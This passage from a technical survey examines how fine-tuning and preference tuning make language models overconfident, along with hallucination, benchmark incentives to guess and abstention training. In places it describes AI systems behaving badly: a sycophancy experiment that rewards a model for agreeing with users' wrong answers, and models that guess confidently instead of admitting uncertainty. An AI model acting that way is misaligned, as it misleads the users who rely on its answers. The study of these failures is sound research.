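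These findings are easier to reconcile because Xie and colleagues began with a model that reinforcement learning had already made overconfident, whereas Huang and colleagues began with base models. After SFT, ECE was between 0.013 and 0.066 on the seven tasks in the first study and between 0.038 and 0.134 on MMLU for the two larger models in the second, so the ranges overlap. SFT could improve calibration in an overconfident model and worsen it in a well-calibrated one.

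Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, show that the starting point doesn't explain everything. Xie and colleagues and Wang, Shi and colleagues both tuned instruction-tuned models on BoolQ's training questions and measured the probability of the chosen answer. Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 89.3% with an ECE of 0.013, while Llama3-8B reached 90.1% with an ECE of 0.095. Since Llama3-8B was wrong only 9.9% of the time, it must have given nearly every chosen answer a probability close to 1.

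The amount of training is a plausible reason for the difference. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps, which covered their 35,000 examples only about one and a half times, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them. A model gets the best average proper score on new data by giving the true probabilities, but on a fixed set of examples with one answer each, it gets the lowest loss by giving every example answer 100%. The longer it trains on the same examples, the closer it can get to doing so.

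Removing the incentive to reach 100% confidence on known facts improved calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues applied label smoothing only to examples that the model already seemed to know. On OpenBookQA, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama3-8B from 0.112 to 0.025, while accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%.

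## Overconfidence from preference tuning

The people or AI models that judge answers in preference tuning may prefer an answer because it is accurate, but also because it sounds confident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the first report of damage to calibration to GPT-4, which became less well calibrated after tuning that included RLHF. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average token probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

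### The DPO loss

DPO is easier to analyse than RLHF because a single formula describes the training. RLHF trains the model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. As in the analysis of majority votes, the best distribution under that objective multiplies each response's reference probability by *e*^(reward/*β*), then rescales the results to sum to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how DPO inverts this formula to get rewards from probabilities. The ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability determines its reward, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when two responses are compared.

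A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers the first response. DPO minimises the log loss of that prediction:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where *y*_w is the preferred response, *y*_l is the rejected one, *π*_ref is the reference model and *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)). The margin Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents this simple loss as a way to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

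The log loss is a proper scoring rule, but Xie and colleagues point out that DPO applies it to preferences, not to the model's own responses. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and the data contain many judgements of this pair. The loss is lowest when *σ*(*β*Δ) is 0.7, so *β*Δ is about 0.85. With *β* = 0.1, Δ is then 8.5, and training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. A model that started with 50% on each response would end with 99.98% on A. Its estimate of the judges' preference would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would almost never give the response that 30% of judges preferred. This shift would be spread over hundreds of tokens in a long response, but over only a few in a short factual answer.

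### A push that never stops

A typical preference dataset has only one judgement per pair, so the loss has no lowest point at a finite margin. Its slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The slope of the loss is negative at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. With *β* = 0.1, the slope flattens from −0.05 at a margin of 0 to −0.027 at 10 and −0.0007 at 50. If the margin were a free parameter, it would eventually grow with the logarithm of training time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) observes that standard DPO also makes no explicit allowance for how strong a preference is.

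Whether the model has already learned a fact does not affect the initial push either, because the model and the reference start out identical and Δ is zero for every pair. Suppose one pair offers two founding dates for a small university, and the model assigns them equal probability. DPO initially pushes just as hard toward the preferred date as it would if the model had learned the correct one.

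Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, turn this observation into a theorem about facts that the reference model doesn't know. They conclude that DPO drives the margin Δ to infinity and the model's entropy to zero. But an infinite margin doesn't imply zero entropy, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If the model initially gives a probability of one third each to the preferred date, the rejected date and another date, moving the rejected date's probability equally to the other two makes Δ infinite but leaves an entropy of 1 bit.

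The theorem also concerns facts that appear in the training pairs. Huang, Li and colleagues measured errors on other questions, where extra certainty could arise only through shared parameters. Experiments are needed to establish how much of the extra certainty carries over to those questions.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata facts about both famous and obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The models answered with greedy decoding. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95.

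| Model (base → tuned) | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share wrong among answers at 0.95 or above | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
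| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Tuning increased the number of confident errors by a factor of 10 to 35. These multiples are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors. Tuning also increased the number of confident right answers, from 2,378 to 4,133 in Mistral-7B, so a rise in confident errors alone would not prove that calibration got worse. The share of confident answers that are wrong is a better measure. In a calibrated model, it would be at most 5% at a confidence of 0.95 or above. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

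Some of the errors concern well-known facts. The tuned Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992. Such errors also tend to persist under repeated sampling, which makes them hard to filter out. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted.

### Did the grading produce the result?

Measured accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, which is suspicious because instruction tuning usually raises scores on question-answering tests. A program extracted each answer and compared it with a list of accepted names. The base models' prompt included two solved examples with a bare name as the answer, while the tuned models were only told to answer that way. A tuned model could therefore lose credit for a right answer in an unexpected form. A refusal would also count as wrong.

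The paper's breakdown by question set instead shows accuracy rising with tuning. Mistral-7B improves from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The counts of confident errors also differ. For Qwen3-8B, they rise 35-fold in the main results, from 50 to 1,768, but 10-fold in the breakdown, from 92 to 924. The two sets of figures cannot come from the same models, prompts and grading. Confident errors rise steeply in both, so the direction of that change is much more trustworthy than its size.

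Grading mistakes from string matching explain very little of the rise in confident errors. Two annotators checked 500 answers counted as confident errors, 100 per model family, and confirmed that 493 were false. They did not check wrong answers with lower confidence, so their audit doesn't show how much grading mistakes contributed to the fall in accuracy.

Grading mistakes could also have inflated ECE, but correcting a grade changes ECE by no more than it changes accuracy. Even if bad grading caused LLaMA-3.1-8B's entire 9.7-point drop in accuracy, its ECE after tuning would still be at least 0.165, compared with 0.018 before.

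Multiple-choice tests avoid string matching. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Tuning raised both accuracy and ECE in all six pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1% and ECE from 0.066 to 0.167. This is strong evidence that tuned models are less well calibrated, regardless of how accuracy changed in *The Alignment Paradox*.

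### The contribution of the chat format

Users normally use a tuned model through a chat template, which marks the user's message and the model's reply. Huang, Li and colleagues tested whether this format causes the overconfidence by also giving three tuned models the question without the template.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt | Plain prompt relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
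| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

Without the template, confident errors were still 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as in the base models, so the format can't be the only cause. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that parameter changes account for most of the effect, but the counts support this less clearly, since removing the template eliminated about half of the additional errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt contained an instruction and two solved examples that the plain prompt lacked.

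Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues better isolated the effect of tuning by giving the base and tuned models the same plain prompt. On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131, and the chat template added only another 0.027. The prompt format may matter more for open questions, where it can change the answer's wording and length, than for multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter.

Part of the template's effect appears to come from labelling the answer as the model's own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's reply, tuned models became more confident that the same answer was correct. Confidence rose by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the token "true", 18 when measured by a stated percentage, and 27 when measured by verbal ratings such as "high".

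### Separating preference tuning from the other stages

Comparing a base model with its final version doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because developers also use SFT and sometimes RLVR. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore tested Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share wrong among answers at 0.95 or above | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
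|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident and increased the share of its confident answers that were wrong. SFT caused the largest proportional rise in confident errors, while DPO added the largest number, 363 of the 789 extra. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

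Answer length matters much more in a Mistral-7B series, where confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences, and the many possible wordings lowered its average token probability even when it had little uncertainty about the fact. When the confidence threshold was lowered to 0.80, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341). The fifty-fold rise from SFT to DPO therefore overstates the effect of DPO.

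*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of wording by drawing 50 answers per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In a closely related Mistral-7B series, the DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT models were better.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory offers a reason for the difference in calibration between base models and those tuned with DPO. Suppose that, on each of a set of questions, a model gives its leading answer 70% of the time, but only 60% of those leading answers are right. The model could lower its log loss by shifting some probability away from them. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that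 are easy for the model to learn, which would explain why base models are often calibrated without being trained for it. DPO minimises a different loss, so it has no comparable tendency to correct a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

### Where certainty appears inside the model

Huang, Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to trace how confidence develops inside the network. This technique converts the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. For answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, Mistral-7B's top token led the runner-up by at most about 0.3 points through layer 26 of 32. The lead then grew to more than 4 points within three layers. A 4-point lead makes a token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

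Confidence in right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path in both the base and tuned models, partly because the comparison included only answers that ended with high confidence. The late rise in confidence therefore describes how the network produces confident answers in general and doesn't show that tuning created this process. Tuning did greatly increase the number of wrong answers that reached high confidence.

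When a model got a well-known fact wrong, it often still ranked the right answer high. Among the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA. Qwen3-8B, for example, placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with 0.989 confidence. "Belgium" ranked second halfway through the network but had dropped to 18th by the second-to-last layer. On obscure facts, the model more often seemed to lack the answer.

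Some information about correctness survives tuning. A simple classifier using Mistral-7B's internal state at layer 24 separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.786 after ten epochs of DPO and 0.781 without DPO. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for stated confidence. Patterns of internal activity that represent confidence in base models could also raise or lower the confidence stated by their tuned versions. Tuned models may therefore be overconfident partly because their outputs poorly reflect information the models still hold.

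### Ten epochs of standard DPO

The most direct test of DPO started from the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Huang, Li and colleagues trained it on 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The first epoch raised the number of confident errors only slightly, from 1,615 to either 1,630 or 1,641, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. The count peaked at 2,409 after eight epochs, 49% above the start, while accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. (The tables also disagree about the second to fifth epochs, but they agree on the peak.)

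Huang, Li and colleagues describe this as a stress test, and its results are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary amounts of DPO. The developer had already tuned the starting model, so much of its overconfidence predated the experiment. Ten passes through a small dataset could also cause general overfitting, which might explain the fall in accuracy.

Larger margins did not always come with more confident errors. Between the eighth and tenth epochs, the leading first token moved further ahead of the runner-up, but confident errors fell to 2,137. One epoch on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset produced a smaller lead than one epoch on UltraFeedback (3.67 points against 3.90) but more confident errors (1,718 against 1,630). Raising *β* from 0.1 to 0.2, which ties the model more closely to the reference, gave 1,595 confident errors, slightly fewer than before training. Huang, Li and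 colleagues propose capping the margin, mainly for long training runs.

In Qwen3-8B, the margin stayed at about 2.2 points. Huang, Li and colleagues connect this to the model's high initial entropy, but their theorem predicts runaway margins where the reference model is uncertain. The negative slope of the DPO loss is therefore not enough to predict what happens on questions outside the training data. The released Qwen3-8B still had the largest proportional rise in confident errors in the main results, so runaway DPO margins are probably not the main cause of its overconfidence.

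### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model favours one response more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer *y*_w. In the example with *β* = 0.1, the left-hand side would be 99.98% and the right-hand side 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

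Xiao and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one tuned with RLHF and three with DPO. On questions from MMLU and two other datasets, ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. These figures don't indicate how common the problem is, because they chose the models for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

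A short round of SFT removed most of the overconfidence. After training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their answers, the four models had an ECE of 0.024 to 0.065, and their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. ECE also fell on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training, from 0.132 to 0.042 for Mistral-7B. The models kept most of their gains from preference tuning, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses. Preference tuning therefore need not leave a model overconfident, at least on multiple-choice questions. This doesn't show that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, however, since training on correct answers could reduce overconfidence from any source.

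*BaseCal* (2026) lists several explanations for overconfidence from earlier research, including bias in reward models, forgetting, and overlap between tuning data and pretraining data. Bias in reward models applies specifically to RLHF. If the reward model scores confident answers highly even when they are wrong, the language model receives higher rewards for sounding confident. These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably differs between models.

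### Rewarding agreement with the user

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can also make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of the facts. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding this behaviour damages calibration, using GRPO instead of preference pairs. Each prompt proposed a wrong answer to a trivia question and invited Qwen3-8B to agree. A response earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 otherwise, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

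ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103 after 750 training steps. Sahoo found that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment does not demonstrate the collapse in the paper's title, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect. He estimates that reliably detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

The training may also have been too weak. In two of the three prompts Sahoo inspected before training, the model corrected the user. When all the responses to a prompt contradict the user in similar language, they earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. The starting model is another limitation. Sahoo calls it a pretrained baseline, but *The Alignment Paradox* lists the same release as instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore measured the effect of further training on a model that may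 already have lost much of its calibration.

The measured calibration of that release also depends heavily on the test. Its ECE was 0.097 in Sahoo's experiment, where confidence was the probability of an option letter, and 0.400 in *The Alignment Paradox*, where the model had to give short factual answers.

### Larger models and frontier systems

*The Alignment Paradox* tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and greater size did not reduce confident errors within that range. Qwen3-14B made more of them than Qwen3-8B after tuning, in both sets of results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues covered a wider range and found lower ECE in the larger model of each family. With the chat template, ECE was 0.167 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.109 for the 70B version. It was 0.242 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.137 for the one with 30 billion.

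Much of that improvement follows from higher accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 20 points, while one that is right half the time can overstate it by up to 50. Dividing ECE by the error rate gives almost the same result for the two Llama models, 0.54 and 0.53. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Among the overconfident models, the more accurate ones were hardly better calibrated than this limit on overstatement requires. A frontier model may therefore make few confident errors on ordinary trivia but still be badly overconfident on questions near the edge of its knowledge.

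The leading labs don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them. Tests of finished systems, such as those of o1-preview and GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier, give mixed results and don't separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of other training stages.

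## Hallucination, guessing and declining to answer

A model can avoid an error by declining a question it can't answer, but models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn.

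The model was uncertain of the date and guessed a different day each time, so anyone who asked twice would have noticed that it was guessing. If it had said 3 July on every attempt, repeated sampling would not have revealed this.

Missing knowledge, guessing and confident guessing need different remedies. Missing facts have to be supplied, but a model that guesses can be trained to decline instead. False certainty is harder to remove once tuning has created it, because little in the model then distinguishes a guess from a known fact.

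### Is a hedged mistake a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, uses the word for any false information that a language model outputs. On this broad definition, "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not sure" is a hallucination if the date is wrong.

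Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define hallucination more narrowly, as an error that the model states without appropriate qualification. Under this definition, the hedged reply about 3 July is a hypothesis for the user to check.

In this definition, a "confident" error is one that the model words confidently, whereas the counts of confident errors after preference tuning used token probability. Yona and colleagues connect wording to probability through "faithful uncertainty". A model's wording is faithful if the model hedges answers that it would probably contradict when asked again, and plainly states those that it would repeat. The wrong answer to question 1 in the two-question example shows how the definitions differ.

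| Wrong answer to question 1 | Broad definition | Narrow definition | Is the wording faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% agreement, stated plainly | Hallucination | Hallucination | No |
| 40% agreement, hedged | Hallucination | Hypothesis | Yes |
| 100% agreement after sharpening, stated plainly | Hallucination | Hallucination | Yes |

Sharpening makes the plain statement faithful without making it true. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only further knowledge can correct. That description fits a misconception learned in pretraining, but it fits the sharpened model badly, because that model had a usable doubt about question 1 until tuning removed it. They do list how to tune a model without erasing the base model's uncertainty as an open problem.

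Under the narrow definition, a model could also avoid hallucinating entirely by hedging every answer equally, but its hedges would be as uninformative as a constant 70% confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that answer.

### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements to be judged are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from the set of plausible errors, *E*. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Its errors in the two tasks are related by

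$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_judge is its error rate as a judge and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small for the same reason that base models are often calibrated: a simple adjustment would otherwise lower the log loss. A well-pretrained model that can't recognise false statements will therefore also write them.

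Judging is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. How many birthdays the training text leaves out can be estimated from how many it states exactly once. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this share, the singleton rate *s*, to prove that with at least 99% probability

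$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The correction terms matter in smaller samples. With *δ* at zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and only 8% for one million.

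The theorem applies to false answers whether or not the model is confident in them. A model with no information about a birthday could give each of the 365 dates the same probability, for an entropy of 8.5 bits. Almost every date it sampled would be wrong, but its confidence in each would be very low. Pretraining can therefore explain a guess like DeepSeek-V3's without explaining why a model would be certain of it.

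The theorem is also consistent with a finished system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but its *δ* is large because "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

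Some errors don't involve rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for this task, since both presumably had similar training data.

### When a guess pays

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*, so any answer that might be right scores higher on average than declining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

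Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, use this kind of grading. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The survey shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. RLVR with the same rewards builds this incentive into training, because declining never gets a higher reward than a wrong answer.

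A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of an answer is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Declining still earns 0, so answering pays only when *q* exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

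Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. If a test leaves the threshold unstated, a model that often declines to answer will do best under some penalties, and a model that often guesses will do best under others. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every setting by declining whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold. The model can do this only if its confidence tracks its chance of being right.

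### How sharpening defeats the threshold

The two-question example shows what happens when tuning breaks that link. Suppose the threshold is 50%, so the penalty for an error is 1 point, and the model gives its most likely answer whenever that answer's probability is above the threshold.

| Model | Question 1 (top answer wrong) | Question 2 (top answer right) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40%: declines, 0 | 60%: answers, +1 | 1 |
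| After one sharpening update | 64%: answers, −1 | 80%: answers, +1 | 0 |
| Fully sharpened | 100%: answers, −1 | 100%: answers, +1 | 0 |

Neither top answer has changed. The sharpened model loses a point only because it no longer declines question 1. A test without penalties would not show the damage, since all three versions would score 1. A higher penalty would make it more visible. At a threshold of 90%, the original model declines both questions and scores 0, while the fully sharpened model scores −8.

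After one update, a developer could still make the model decline question 1 and answer question 2 again by raising its own cut-off to 70%. Further sharpening narrows the range of cut-offs that work until, in the limit, none is left, because the model assigns maximum probability to its wrong answer as well as its right one. Instructing the model to answer only when confident would not help, for the same reason. Any remedy would have to use other information, such as the signs of correctness that remain in a tuned model's internal state.

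### What caution costs in right answers

Even a model that has kept its uncertainty can't decline only the questions it would get wrong. Yona and colleagues give the example of a simulated model that is well calibrated, has an error rate of 25% and ranks its answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining, it must withhold 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, then out of 100 questions it goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right and 5 wrong.

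With a penalty of 1 point per error, the score falls from 50 to 31. The cautious version does better only if the penalty is about 2 points or more, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 66%.

In the same simulation, better ranking reduces the share of right answers lost. That share is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate their errors from their knowledge, especially on obscure facts.

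This is why they prefer hedging over declining to answer. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers. Withholding them all avoids the 40% that are wrong but also loses the 60% that are right. Hedging keeps the right answers and marks the whole group as doubtful.

Other researchers argue, contrary to this conjecture, that models do represent the truth internally and that better methods could extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt this because classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's internal state often fail on new kinds of questions. Those failures are evidence against existing classifiers, but they don't show that better ones are impossible. Developers could also train a model to better distinguish its errors from its correct answers, instead of only extracting what it already represents.

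### Guessing rates in current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the two have equal weight, as under a 50% confidence threshold.

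The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

This metric measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. It uses the broad definition of hallucination and doesn't account for confidence, so uncertain wrong guesses and confident errors count equally.

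Leading models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon's was the lowest, at 4%.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. Before either model's release, the highest accuracy on the benchmark's page was about 68%. If Astra matched that, a hallucination rate of 59% would mean that it gave wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 32% of questions, or about 19% of all questions.

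The net scores can be used to estimate how many right answers the other models lost by being cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on 17%, while Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%. Carbon scores higher with a penalty of 1 point per error, but Opus would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point. Argon was outside the top three, so its net score was at most 46. Combined with its hallucination rate of 4%, this means that Argon made very few errors but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

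Carbon's results are difficult to reconcile with the pessimistic conjecture. If it would get 70% of the questions right when forced to answer them all, slightly above the best accuracy on the benchmark's page, then by declining it lost about 16% of its right answers and avoided about 85% of its errors. Yona and colleagues' simulated model lost 52% of its right answers to avoid 80% of its errors. The 70% is an assumption, since the benchmark doesn't force models to answer, but Carbon appears to separate errors from right answers much better than the methods Yona and colleagues reviewed.

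These figures don't show which kind of tuning caused the differences, because the models also differ in pretraining, size and instructions. Rates can also change between generations. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable, but that change alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 88% to 11%.

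### Training a model to say it is unsure

ConfQA, a method from Meta, shows how one kind of tuning can affect guessing when the starting model is known. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models' stated confidence was good enough to decide when to answer, and found that it was not. On CRAG, a set of simple and multi-step factual questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right only 33% of the time when it stated 80% confidence.

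Huang, Xu and colleagues then had the model answer questions built from DBpedia, a database of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. A larger model checked each answer against the database. If the answer was right, the training example kept the right answer as its target; otherwise the target became "I am unsure about the answer". They used 3,000 such examples for one pass of supervised fine-tuning, with an instruction to answer only if confident, and gave the same instruction during testing.

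| Questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0% → 31.5% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 22.0% → 63.3% |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8% → 32.5% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 34.2% → 63.3% |
| CRAG | 58.7% → 39.4% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 15.6% → 56.2% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 44.1% → 93.1% |

Wrong answers fell to about 5% or less on all four sets, three of which came from outside the training data. As with DeepSeek-V3 and the birthday, asking the model to be careful did little without training. The instruction alone reduced the original model's wrong answers on SimpleQA only from 35.9% to 35.2%, while right answers fell from 20.0% to 16.8%.

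On SimpleQA, the tuned model withheld 93.1% of its answers and lost three quarters of its right ones. On DBpedia, right answers fell by 20.5 points and wrong ones by 20.8, so the difference between them barely changed, from 26.0 to 26.3. A user who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good would therefore have gained almost nothing. If an error counted three times as much as a right answer, the score would have risen from −26 to about 16.

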